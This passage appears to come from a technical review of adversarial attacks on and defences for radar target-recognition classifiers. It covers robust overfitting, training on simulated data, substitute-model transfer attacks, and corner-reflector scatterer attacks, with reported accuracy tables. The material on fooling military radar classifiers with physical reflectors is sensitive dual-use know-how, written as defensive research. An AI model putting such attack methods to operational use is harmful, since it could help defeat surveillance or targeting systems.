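A calculation for an image the size of an MSTAR chip (d = 16,384) shows why. Suppose the pattern is +1 or −1 in every pixel and the noise has a standard deviation of 5.66. A template made from one example is then mostly noise. This does little harm on ordinary images, because the template's noise is unrelated to the noise in a new image and its effect mostly averages out over the pixels. But an attacker who knows the template can shift every pixel in the direction opposite to the template's value there, even where that value is mostly noise. A shift of about 0.22 per pixel is then enough to fool the classifier on a typical image. The attacker needs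 a shift of about 0.86 if the template is the average of 32 examples, and 1 if the template is perfect.

For an MSTAR chip, √d is 128. This figure can't be used to predict how many more examples radar needs, because the theorem leaves constants unspecified and neighbouring pixels in a real chip are not independent. The attack in the proof uses one fixed perturbation per class, computed from the training data alone, and works against every learning method, so an opponent with similar data may not need access to the classifier.

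How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. If nearly all pixels are black or white, a classifier can round each one and erase any small change, so one example can again be enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding layer helped on handwritten digits but not on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Speckle gives radar images many intermediate grey levels, so they are probably closer to photographs in this respect. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of later research, calls this extra requirement the sample complexity gap.

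The gap also appears with real images. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. Its clean test accuracy was 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

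### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at 8/255. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust error on test images fell to a low of 43.2% soon after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. It rarely happens in ordinary training, and developers usually train for as long as they can.

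The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, robust error at 4/255 rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%. Early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training where robust error was lowest, worked best as a remedy. Changing the size of the network did not prevent the problem. Chen and colleagues may be right that large networks overfit small SAR datasets, but using a smaller one may not solve the problem.

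Robust overfitting also affects comparisons between methods. The robust error reported for TRADES, 43.4%, seemed a large improvement on PGD training, but PGD training with early stopping reached 43.2%. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. A five-point lead for one defence over another on MSTAR could therefore be due to when each run stopped.

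Early stopping is harder with so few chips. A developer who sets aside a tenth of MSTAR's 2,747 training chips has about 275 for finding when robust error is lowest. At 75% robust accuracy, the 95% confidence interval on 275 chips is about ±5 points, wide enough to hide much of the rise in error that Rice and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. If the chips are picked at random, the training set will also contain images of the same vehicles from about one degree away, so the held-out chips may not reveal overfitting. Setting aside a whole range of viewing angles would be a stricter check.

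Adversarial training may still raise clean accuracy when data are this scarce, as Tsipras and colleagues found, even if the network has too few examples to be robust on new images.

### How MSTAR flatters a classifier

More than half of studies on SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), although accuracy on it has levelled off near 99%. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) explains that the standard test is so easy because the training and test images show the same vehicles in the same configuration, at the same places in the field and from almost the same directions. Only the depression angle differs, by two degrees.

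A classifier can do well on such a test by remembering its training chips, which inflates clean accuracy and can inflate robust accuracy too. Suppose a test chip differs from a training chip by at most r in every pixel, and the network correctly classifies every image within ε of that training chip. It must then also correctly classify every image within ε − r of the test chip. Speckle probably keeps most real chips too far apart for this argument to apply directly, but it applies loosely to the features a network extracts. Some of the robustness measured on MSTAR may therefore extend to the test chips only because they are so similar to the training chips.

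The background is another source of inflated accuracy. MSTAR covers three grassland sites, but Liu and colleagues point out that most of the public images come from one of them. Each vehicle stood in the same spot for training and testing, so a network can use the surrounding ground to identify the class. Shaya's network reached 73.3% this way with the vehicle blanked out. Relying on the background could raise or lower robust accuracy. An attacker can easily reverse faint differences in ground texture, so a network that relies on them will look fragile. But if the average ground brightness of two classes differs by more than twice the perturbation budget, no permitted change can make one look like the other, and a network could keep its robust accuracy by recognising the ground instead of the vehicle.

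MSTAR also has few vehicles of each type. Only the BMP2 and the T72 have three, which differ in details such as side skirts and fuel barrels. Camus and colleagues trained a standard network with just one T72 at a time and tested it on all three. The table shows its average accuracy on unaltered T72 chips, by serial number.

| T72 used for testing | Trained on 132 | Trained on 812 | Trained on S7 |
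|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 93.13% | 72.02% | 70.92% |
| 812 | 64.78% | 96.14% | 84.31% |
| S7 | 64.95% | 72.42% | 91.00% |

Accuracy averaged 93.44% on the T72 from the training set and 71.59% on the other two. For the BMP2 it fell from 80.45% to 67.65%. The differences between vehicles of the same type caused about as many errors as some attacks do. Since robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, a network like this one would have a robust accuracy of at most about 72% on an unfamiliar T72. ARMOR and UACL used the split with one vehicle per class, so their results do not show how robust the networks would be on a different vehicle of the same type.

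The vehicles in MSTAR are also always centred, alone and on open ground. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, reports that modest offsets and rotations of the target greatly reduced accuracy in preliminary experiments on a newer dataset.

### Training on SAMPLE's simulated images

Simulation can supply images of vehicles and viewing angles that nobody has measured. A simulator needs the radar's settings, a 3D model of the vehicle and a description of its materials. Simulated images differ somewhat from measured ones, and *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* calls this difference the "synthetic/measurement gap". The US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE for studying this gap. The dataset pairs 1,345 measured chips of ten vehicles with simulated versions of the same views.

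Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained classifiers on SAMPLE's simulated chips alone and tested them on measured ones. They tried adversarial training with PGD alongside several simpler techniques:

- Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the true class.
- Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

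Adversarial training can help a network trained on simulated radar images even though the test images have not been attacked. This is probably because it discourages the network from relying on details that a small change to the image can reverse, and a simulator is likely to get many of those details wrong.

Adversarial training improved accuracy on SAMPLE, but Gaussian noise and dropout improved it more. A ResNet18 with no extra technique classified 63.84% of the measured chips correctly, compared with 76.78% with adversarial training and 88.28% with noise and dropout. Adding adversarial training to noise and dropout raised accuracy only to 89.50%. In voting ensembles, the best combinations reached about 95%.

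Camus and colleagues argue that SAMPLE makes the task too easy. Its creators modelled the same vehicles that the radar had measured and used notes and photographs from the measurement campaign to match their equipment. They also shifted each measured chip to line up with its simulated partner, which in practice would require already knowing which vehicle the chip showed. When Camus and colleagues undid the alignment and added the other T72s and BMP2s, the best accuracy without further changes to the training fell from 91% to 49%.

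### MOCEM and domain randomisation

To make a harder test, Camus and colleagues simulated the ten MSTAR vehicles with MOCEM, a simulator that their company, Scalian DS, develops for the French defence ministry. They used one ready-made model per class from the internet and simulated it at every half degree of viewing direction and at three depression angles. The models had many errors. The truck was 40 cm too long and lacked its front winch, the bulldozer's blade was in the wrong position, and a log on the back of the air-defence vehicle had the radar properties of metal.

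They then repeated the earlier techniques with a ResNet18, which they trained on these simulations and tested on the 3,203 measured chips of the larger MSTAR test set. For the last column, they also randomly shifted the training images by up to five pixels. The MOCEM figures are averages over 50 training runs.

| Training | SAMPLE | MOCEM to MSTAR | With random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra technique | 63.84% | 23.52% | 43.06% |
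| Label smoothing | 77.49% | 23.95% | 44.37% |
| Mixup | 80.10% | 21.26% | 35.97% |
| Adversarial training | 76.78% | 27.20% | 54.48% |
| Noise and dropout | 88.28% | 21.00% | 30.01% |
| Noise, dropout and adversarial training | 89.50% | 21.87% | 36.94% |

Noise and dropout, which had worked well on SAMPLE, made the results worse here. Adversarial training was the most useful single technique, but 54% was still a poor result.

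Camus and colleagues improved it with domain randomisation, a technique from robotics that varies the simulated conditions so widely that the real ones should fall somewhere among them. In every pass through the data, their program draws new settings for each image:

- The range resolution varies from 0.20 to 0.35 m and the sideways resolution from 0.21 to 0.35 m.
- The brightness of the ground varies from −20 to −5 decibels, a factor of about 30 in power, and the statistical distribution of its grain also varies.
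- The receiver noise varies from −25 to −15 decibels.
- The vehicle moves by up to five pixels in each direction.
- Of the target's points that are brighter than half the maximum, a random half are set to zero.

The program also applies a one-step attack to the training images, a version of FGSM with an l2 limit of 2. On a 128 × 128 chip with pixels from 0 to 1, that would allow a change of about 4/255 to every pixel, or a switch from black to white in four pixels. The one-step attack gave better results than the 50-step PGD attack of Inkawhich and colleagues. Training on a stronger attack should help more against an opponent, but it need not help more with errors in a simulator, which are not chosen to do the most damage.

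The final classifier averages the predictions of ten networks of a larger type, DenseNet121. At test time, it also averages its predictions over 20 randomly shifted copies of each chip. Its mean accuracy on the measured MSTAR chips was 75.34%.

That 75.34% is clean accuracy, so it can't be compared with ARMOR's robust accuracies of 75% to 84%. The paper's title calls the method robust because the method tolerates the difference between simulated and measured images, and the experiments include no attack on the measured chips. To measure robust accuracy, a tester would have to attack all ten networks together and average the gradients over random shifts, because the shifts are part of the classifier.

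Camus and colleagues removed the parts of their method one after another to see what each contributed:

| Version | Accuracy on measured chips |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.34% |
| Without the 20 shifted copies | 74.24% |
| With one network instead of ten | 73.36% |
| With ResNet18 instead of DenseNet121 | 66.70% |
| Without adversarial training | 50.48% |
| Without domain randomisation | 25.53% to 43.06% |
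| Without random shifts | 19.26% to 23.52% |

Each row also lacks everything removed in the rows above it. The ranges in the last two rows come from using two fixed values for ground brightness. The higher figure in each range comes from the value closer to the actual ground brightness in MSTAR, which a developer would not normally know in advance.

Adversarial training added 16 points on top of domain randomisation. In the earlier comparison, which used a different attack, it added 11 points on top of random shifts alone. The two techniques therefore seem to complement each other. Domain randomisation covers errors that a developer can list, such as the wrong ground brightness, and adversarial training may cover some errors that nobody thought of.

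More simulated data also improved the results considerably. In a smaller test with five vehicles and a limited range of directions, the method reached 64.08% with 386 simulated images and 78.82% with 2,215.

The method scored 77.22% on the T72 and 80.16% on the BMP2, while the networks trained on real images of a different example of the same vehicle scored 71.59% and 67.65%. The comparison is rough because the networks also differed, but it suggests that varied simulations can be about as useful as real images of a single vehicle. The method did much worse on some other classes, scoring only 47.62% on the BRDM2.

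### Faster simulation and varied ground

In August 2026 the same group published much better results in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026). They replaced MOCEM with Salsa, a ray-tracing simulator that runs on a graphics processor. Salsa produced 21,600 training images in about seven minutes, whereas the MOCEM simulations had taken two weeks on two ordinary computers. They still trained with FGSM and domain randomisation, and accuracy on the measured MSTAR chips reached 86%.

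Much of this paper is about echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. Networks trained on images without these echoes scored 77.93%, and simulating them over perfectly flat ground raised that only to 79.43%. With rough ground, accuracy ranged from 82.34% to 86.42%, depending on the surface. Picking the best surface by its MSTAR score would mean tuning on the test set. A network trained on a random mix of nine surfaces avoided that choice and scored 86.5%, and an average of five such networks scored 87%.

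The paper reports no run without adversarial training, so it is unclear how much of the 86% depends on it. The improvement over 2022 could come from the simulator, more precise modelling of where reflectors fall within a pixel, or training for twice as many passes.

Unlike the 2022 paper, this one includes attacked test images. The group simulated a test set with new ground surfaces and applied adversarial attacks to it to imitate the difference between simulated and measured images. The networks trained on mixed ground classified 93.59% of these images correctly. The paper doesn't give a perturbation budget or specify which network the attack targeted, so the figure is weak evidence of robustness to an opponent. The networks were more accurate on these attacked simulations than on unaltered measurements, so the attacks were milder than the difference they were meant to imitate.

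### Attacks computed from simulated images

Attackers can use simulations too. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can simulate the vehicles but has neither the classifier nor any measured images. This is plausible for an army protecting its own tanks, since it knows their shape and can estimate the radar's frequency and viewing angle from the signals it receives.

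The attacker trains a substitute network on SAMPLE's simulated chips, runs ten-step PGD at 16/255 on each simulated chip, and adds the resulting perturbation to the matching measured chip. Peng and colleagues tested the altered chips on eleven networks trained normally on measured data. The table shows the average fooling rate (the share of attacked chips that the networks misclassified) for each of three substitute networks.

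| Substitute network | Trained on measured chips | Trained on simulated chips | Simulated, then tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 51.87% | 24.97% | 47.36% |
| ResNet34 | 49.57% | 17.63% | 46.10% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.35% | 39.02% | 52.72% |

Random noise of the same size fooled the networks less than 0.2% of the time, so even the weakest of these attacks exploited a real vulnerability.

The last column shows results for a method that makes the substitute's gradients more useful for attacking other networks. It adds Gaussian noise to simulated chips to roughly imitate measured ones, then retrains the substitute so that its gradients on clean and noisy versions of a chip point in similar directions. Next, it searches for changes to the network's structure that make the gradients smoother while keeping them close to those of the original substitute. The method needs no measured data but recovers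 most of the advantage of having them. With a stronger attack than PGD, the tuned ConvNeXt fooled the networks 58.34% of the time.

The substitute does not need to be a good classifier for its perturbations to transfer. The original ConvNeXt recognised only 45.58% of the measured chips, compared with 66.47% for ResNet18, but its perturbations transferred better. Part of this advantage came from victim models with the same or a similar design, which its perturbations fooled about 81% of the time.

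The objection that Camus and colleagues raised against SAMPLE also applies here. The simulations match the measured vehicles unusually closely, and each perturbation is added to a chip that shows the same vehicle from the same angle. An army would know its own vehicles well, so accurate models are a fair assumption. It is less likely to know the exact angle from which the radar will see its tank or where the tank will appear in the image, and an error in either could weaken the attack. On the other hand, the eleven networks were tested on the same measured chips they had trained on. Networks usually classify images from their training data with more confidence, so the fooling rate might be higher on new ones.

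Peng and colleagues did not test adversarial training on any of the eleven networks, though it would probably help. Attackers' methods have improved since then. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) reports that further tuning of the substitute makes attacks from simulated data transfer even better.

### Larger datasets and generated images

The ATRNet-STAR dataset could remove several of MSTAR's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, spent nearly two years collecting its 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types, an average of about 4,900 per type. The images show off-centre vehicles in five kinds of scene, at depression angles from 15° to 60°, in two radar bands and at about twice MSTAR's resolution. Methods that had performed well on earlier datasets struggled on this one when the scene or viewing angle changed between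 training and testing.

No one seems to have published a study of adversarial training on ATRNet-STAR yet. The dataset is large enough to repeat Schmidt and colleagues' experiment on radar images by training the same network on increasingly large subsets and plotting clean and robust accuracy for each. Testing on a scene left out of training would also show whether the robustness carries over to a new scene.

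Generated images are another possible source of data. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning* reviews defences built on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. It describes substantial gains in robustness from combining GANs with other generative models, though this requires a lot of memory and computing time. For photographs, Rice and colleagues found that extra unlabelled images were the only addition that sometimes improved on early stopping, so more radar images might help in the same way. However, a generator trained on MSTAR learns from only a handful of vehicles in a few fields, so it can produce more views of those vehicles but has no information about how another T72 would differ.

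## Training against simulated reflectors added to the target

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained on finished images with changes spread over their pixels. An opponent on the ground cannot make such changes, because the radar computes the image from echoes it records itself. Ye, Kannan and colleagues point out in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) that editing the pixels would require breaking into the radar system. The opponent controls only the scene, meaning the vehicle and whatever stands on or near it.

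A reflector added to the scene contributes an echo to every measurement, and the imaging process turns that echo into a patch of changed pixels whose shape the attacker cannot freely choose. Developers can use simulated patches for adversarial training by searching for the reflector that misleads the network most, then training the network to classify the vehicle correctly with that reflector present.

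### From an echo to a spot in the image

The attributed scattering centre model gives the echo of one reflector as a function of the radar frequency f and the viewing angle φ. In the form that Peng and colleagues use, it is

E(f, φ) = A · (j·f/f_c)^α · exp(−j·(4πf/c)·(x cos φ + y sin φ)) · sinc((2πf/c)·L·sin(φ − φ̄)) · exp(−2πf·γ·sin φ)

Here f_c is the centre frequency, c is the speed of light, j is the square root of −1 and sinc(u) means sin(u)/u. The other seven symbols describe the reflector:

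- A is its strength.
- α sets how the strength changes with frequency. It depends on shape and is 1 for a corner where three plates meet, ½ for a cylinder and 0 for a sphere.
- x and y are its positions in range and sideways.
- L is its length and φ̄ its orientation. A long reflector flashes when the radar views it square-on and fades at other angles. For a compact reflector L is 0 and this factor equals 1.
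- γ sets how a compact reflector's strength changes with viewing angle. It is 0 for a long one.

The frequency-dependent term has little effect in the MSTAR data. The radar covers a band of 0.59 GHz around 9.6 GHz, so f/f_c stays between about 0.97 and 1.03, and even α = 1 changes the echo's strength by only 3% either way.

The position term matters most, because it is how the radar locates the reflector. A reflector's distance affects the phase of the returning wave, which is how far the wave is through its cycle. Moving the reflector 25 cm further away adds one full cycle to the phase change between the lowest and highest frequencies in the band. The inverse Fourier transform separates the recorded signal by how fast its phase changes with frequency, and places the energy at each rate at the corresponding distance in the image.

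It cannot do this exactly, since the radar records only a limited band of frequencies and a limited range of angles. Two rates that differ by less than one turn across the band look nearly the same. A perfect point therefore becomes a central spot surrounded by side lobes. Without a window function, the side lobes reach about a fifth of the spot's height. The window function lowers them but widens the spot. Zero-padding spaces the pixels about 17 cm apart in range, closer than the 25 cm the radar can resolve, so every reflector changes more than one pixel.

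Peng and colleagues compute the reflector's image in this way, take its magnitude and add it to the chip. They justify adding images instead of echoes by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but that argument holds only for the complex image, before they take magnitudes. If the vehicle's and reflector's echoes both have magnitude 0.4 in some pixel, the combined magnitude can be anything from 0 to 0.8, depending on their phases, whereas adding the magnitudes always gives 0.8. The simulated reflectors can therefore only brighten pixels, while a real one would also darken some.

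### A classifier trained on adversarial scatterers

Peng and colleagues' 2022 attack searches over the seven numbers that describe each adversarial scatterer instead of over pixel values. Every step from those numbers to the classifier's loss is differentiable, so the attacker can use the gradient to alter the scatterer in ways that raise the loss. The attack limits the number of scatterers and the range of each of the seven numbers, and no scatterer may be brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle. These constraints replace the per-pixel limit ε.

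Small changes to a reflector can make the loss rise and fall repeatedly, so a search that starts in the wrong place gets stuck. The full attack therefore starts from 100 random candidates, improves them for up to 90 iterations and keeps the best. Against eight undefended networks, its average fooling rate was 53.7% with one reflector, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three.

Running the full attack on every training image would take too long, so Peng and colleagues used a faster version for adversarial training, with three scatterers, one candidate and 20 iterations per image, compared with up to 9,000 updates in the full attack. They trained one AConvNet this way and another on PGD examples, then tested both, along with a normally trained AConvNet, against the full scatterer attack and against PGD at 4/255.

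| Test | Normal training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD at 4/255 | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Scatterer training raised accuracy under the scatterer attack by 38 to 45 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. The network was trained only with three scatterers at a time, but the protection extended to attacks with one or two. It also held against a far more thorough search than the one used in training, which is encouraging because networks trained on weak attacks often fail against strong ones. However, three scatterers still made the defended network misclassify more than half of the images. Its average confidence in the wrong class was 80.7% for these errors,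 so rejecting low-confidence answers would not catch many of them.

PGD training gave almost no protection against scatterers. With one scatterer, the two networks were equally accurate. With two or three, the PGD-trained network was ahead by less than three percentage points, which is about the size of the sampling error. Scatterer training lowered accuracy against PGD attacks from 41.9% to 13.4%.

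An opponent who could use either attack would pick the more effective one, so the lowest figure in each column is an upper limit on accuracy against that opponent: 8.1% for the normal network, 13.4% for the scatterer-trained one and 10.9% for the PGD-trained one. By that standard, neither kind of training helped much.

### How far to trust the table

The attacks were tested on 1,000 test chips, 100 per class, that all eight undefended networks classified correctly. The clean figures must come from the full test set, because the normal network would otherwise score 100%. This selection favours easy images, so the accuracies under attack would probably be a little lower on the full test set. With 1,000 chips, the 95% interval is about ±2.4 points around 80.8% and ±3.1 points around 46.3%.

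Peng and colleagues do not explicitly say which network the test attacks targeted, but they probably attacked each network with examples computed on that same network. Three-scatterer examples transferred between undefended networks fooled the second network only 25.7% of the time on average. The rate against the PGD-trained network was 89.1%, which is hard to explain as a transfer attack. Because the defence consists of the network alone, such a white-box attack is already fitted to it.

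It is less clear whether the attack is strong enough. Peng and colleagues chose 90 iterations because fooling rates against undefended networks had levelled off by then, but they don't report checking this for the defended network. Training against scatterers could have made the loss more rugged and the search more likely to get stuck. A longer search, or one that uses no gradients, would settle this. Until one is run, the 46.3% is best read as an upper limit.

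The result also depends on how bright a reflector is allowed to be. The program divides each chip by its brightest pixel, so a reflector brighter than the vehicle dims everything else in the image. In a separate test on 100 images, allowing a single reflector to be slightly brighter than the vehicle's brightest point raised the average fooling rate against undefended networks from 45.6% to 69.0%. The defended network was not tested against these brighter reflectors. Scaling every chip by the same fixed value would remove this dimming.

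Finally, all three columns describe one type of network, AConvNet, apparently trained once in each way. The next comparison shows that AConvNet is an unusual case.

### Why one kind of training does not help with the other

The two attacks change an image in very different ways. Peng and colleagues measured the average size of their perturbations, which allows a comparison on the 88 × 88 pixel chips that AConvNet takes as input:

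| | PGD at 4/255 | One scatterer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted change to a pixel | 0.016 | 1 |
| Average change per pixel | up to 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Pixels that hold nearly all of the change | up to 7,744 | about 50 |
| l2 size of the change | up to 1.4 | 2.9 |

A scatterer changes pixels, on average, by only about a fifth as much as PGD is allowed to, but it concentrates the change in under 1% of the image, where single pixels can change by more than 60 times the PGD limit. PGD training examples never contain such large, concentrated changes.

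Peng and colleagues attacked undefended networks with either three simulated scatterers or PGD, using a PGD budget chosen to give a similar average change per pixel. PGD fooled MobileNetV2, a compact network for photographs, on 100% of the images but AConvNet on only 5.3%. The scatterers fooled MobileNetV2 on 74.8% and AConvNet on 91.9%. A developer who tested only with PGD would therefore have picked AConvNet as the safer network, even though it was more vulnerable to the scatterers.

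Chen and colleagues' relevance maps suggest a reason for the first finding. The PGD-trained networks relied on a few bright points, and an added reflector creates another. A network that has learned not to rely on a few bright points must use the many fainter pixels instead, and PGD can alter those. This would explain the second finding, although nobody seems to have drawn such maps for the scatterer-trained network under PGD.

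### Theory of robustness to several perturbation types

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that such a conflict can be unavoidable. It calls two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no classifier can achieve an accuracy, averaged over the two, that is better than guessing.

Their example uses the toy data of Tsipras and colleagues, in which each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, and many weak ones. One attacker may change every feature by a tiny amount (an l∞ limit). The other may make a total change of 2, summed over all features, and can spend it all on one of them. (The sum of the absolute changes is the l1 norm.)

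Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the true class, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds them up gets an average total of 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right about 99.9% of the time. The first attacker can shift every feature by 0.06, which moves the average total to −300 and reverses nearly every answer. The second attacker can only move it to 298, which is harmless.

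A classifier that uses only the strong feature is unaffected by shifts of 0.06, but the second attacker can turn +1 into −1 and flip its answer every time. By the theorem, the average of the two error rates is at least 50% for any classifier on this data.

PGD resembles the first attacker and an adversarial scatterer resembles the second, but only loosely, because the theorem concerns one artificial dataset and a scatterer changes about 50 neighbouring pixels in a fixed pattern. Real images may well contain features that resist both attacks. Even so, the theorem shows that the pattern in the AConvNet results need not come from bad luck or poor tuning.

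The conflict can also run in only one direction. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured it for 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, starting from a network already robust to l∞ changes. Training against norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which change an image in more natural-looking ways, while training against most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones. Training against scatterers also reduced robustness to norm-limited attacks, but PGD training did not improve robustness to scatterers.

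### Training on both kinds of attack

The obvious remedy is to train on scatterers and PGD examples together. Tramèr and Boneh tested two ways of training against several attacks at once. The "avg" strategy trains on an example from every attack for each image, and the "max" strategy trains only on the example with the highest loss. They counted an image as correct only if the network withstood every attack.

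On CIFAR-10, they combined an l∞ limit of 4/255 with an l1 limit of 2000/255:

| Training | Accuracy on the union |
|---|---|
| l∞ only | 16.4% |
| l1 only | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 61.1% |

Networks trained and tested on a single perturbation type reached 71.0% for l∞ and 66.2% for l1, so one network could at best have scored 66.2% on the union. Joint training came within about five points of that, much better than the theorem's worst case. This suggests that a radar network trained on both scatterers and PGD examples should lose some robustness to each but do far better on the union than a network trained on scatterers alone, which scored at most 13.4%.

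Training against both attacks could be harder on MSTAR, which has 2,747 training images compared with CIFAR-10's 50,000. Both of the jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks classified all their training images correctly, so their errors on test images came from a failure to generalise. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that such networks memorise more because they cannot find features robust to both attacks. Training also takes more computation as attacks are added, and the scatterer attack requires more than the other attack.

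Joint training can also produce gradient masking. On handwritten digits, networks trained on three norms at once appeared robust to gradient attacks under all of them, but their accuracy on the union fell to about 50% once the tests included gradient-free attacks. The networks had learned to ignore every pixel value below a threshold. This blocks small l∞ changes but leaves the gradient at zero for most pixels, so gradient attacks under the other norms failed to find the larger changes that would get through. A radar classifier trained on scatterers and PGD together should therefore also be tested with a gradient-free attack. None of the SAR studies of scatterers has reported such a test on a defended network.

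A network that scores well on the union of attacks may still be vulnerable to an opponent who mixes them on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh combined l∞ changes with shifts and rotations, giving each only a share of the attack budget. This cut the accuracy of a jointly trained CIFAR-10 network from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing l∞ with l1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. The nearest radar equivalent would be a reflector on a vehicle that is also off-centre in its chip.

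Robustness to several types of attack at once remains difficult to achieve on photographs. Talluri tested ten defended models from RobustBench and found that their worst accuracy across norms averaged 23.5 points below their l∞ accuracy. In August 2026, *Robust CurveMoE* reported 18.23% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the union of l1, l2 and l∞ attacks, up from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. It reported 39.65% under the same attacks on a set of larger photographs in a hundred classes.

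FACTUAL is the only SAR classifier known to have been trained on both PGD perturbations and simulated scatterers. Wang and colleagues report its accuracy pooled over the two attacks instead of its accuracy on their union, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both. If PGD fools a network on 10% of the images and scatterers fool it on a different 10%, the pooled accuracy is 90% but the accuracy on the union is 80%.

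PGD matters to a radar operator only if an opponent can alter the image's pixels. Ye and colleagues treat such attacks as impractical, and if only reflectors are feasible, the drop from 41.9% to 13.4% matters little compared with the protection gained. In a later study (2024) of attacks computed from simulated images, Peng and colleagues argue that an opponent could reproduce a pixel pattern with a phase-switched screen, a surface that alters the phase of the waves it reflects. Such screens are still in development. Someone with access to the data after image formation could also edit pixels directly, but that is more a problem of computer security than of radar.

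### Reflectors only on the vehicle

The 2022 attack may put a scatterer in the vehicle's shadow. Ye and colleagues object that little radar energy reaches the shadow, so a real reflector there would hardly show in the image. The shadow also moves when the radar's viewing direction changes, while a reflector attached to the vehicle stays in place on it. Their on-target scatterer attack uses the same echo model but adds a term to the search that favors positions on the vehicle.

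In simulations against nine undefended networks on 100 MSTAR chips, the new attack succeeded clearly more often than the 2022 attack. The comparison favors the new attack because every scatterer off the vehicle was removed before scoring. The older attack was not designed for that rule and lost many of its scatterers. The experiment supports restricting the search to scatterers on the vehicle, but it does not show that the new attack is stronger overall.

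A follow-up by the same group gives the accuracies in numbers. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, attacked three networks with one, two and three on-target scatterers:

| On-target scatterers | AConvNet | AlexNet | LConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| One | 47.7% | 41.7% | 37.8% |
| Two | 15.5% | 22.2% | 15.6% |
| Three | 8.0% | 17.1% | 12.8% |

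AConvNet's results are close to the 39.6%, 17.6% and 8.1% that Peng and colleagues found without restricting the reflectors to the vehicle. The comparison is rough because the networks and test images differ, but the restriction does not seem to weaken the attack much when there are two or more reflectors.

The scatterer-trained AConvNet should be at least as accurate against the on-target attack as against the 2022 attack. Both attacks allow the same range of reflectors, so the 2022 attack could also use every on-target arrangement. If it had found the worst arrangement for each image, the on-target attack could not push accuracy below 46.3%. Nobody has tested this network against the on-target attack.

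*SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) criticises the earlier scatterer attacks more broadly, calling them "pseudo physics" because they add a modelled response to a finished image and leave out the imaging process. Its own attack changes how strongly the surfaces of a three-dimensional vehicle model reflect, then forms a new image with the RaySAR simulator. This models how echoes combine more faithfully than adding magnitudes does, but the tests are also simulations.

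### An unknown viewing angle

All of the scatterer attacks so far assume that the attacker knows the radar's viewing direction. The attacker computes a separate arrangement of reflectors for each image and tests it on that same image. On a real vehicle, the reflectors would have to stay in place while the radar flew past from a direction the attacker may not be able to predict.

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. The attacker knows the classifier and the radar's technical specifications but not the viewing angle, and must choose one fixed arrangement of corner reflectors for each type of vehicle. The attacker searches for the arrangement that gives the highest average loss over many viewing directions.

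They also modelled the reflectors in more detail. A corner reflector sends energy back after one, two or three bounces off its plates, and the simulation adds up fifteen such paths for each direction. It then passes the echo through a model of the radar's receiver and image processing. The simulated reflector therefore brightens and fades as the radar moves around it, which the earlier attacks did not represent.

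These are the average fooling rates against an undefended AConvNet:

| Reflectors | Attacker's knowledge of the angle | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four, arranged at random | None | 7.4% |
| Three | None | 40.7% |
| Four | None | 69.1% |
| Eight | None | 82.2% |
| One | Within 45° | 47.3% |
| One | Exact | up to 99.2% |

The random and chosen arrangements both covered all directions, so the gap between 7.4% and 69.1% comes from the search rather than the presence of bright points. Adding reflectors at random to the training images would take little compute, but most of them would not cause errors, and training on them would probably protect the network about as poorly as training on random noise protects against FGSM.

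A single reflector fooled the network almost every time when the attacker knew the angle exactly, but about half the time when the uncertainty was 45°. The scatterer-trained AConvNet's 80.8% comes from an attack with exact knowledge of the angle, so the network might do better against an attacker without it.

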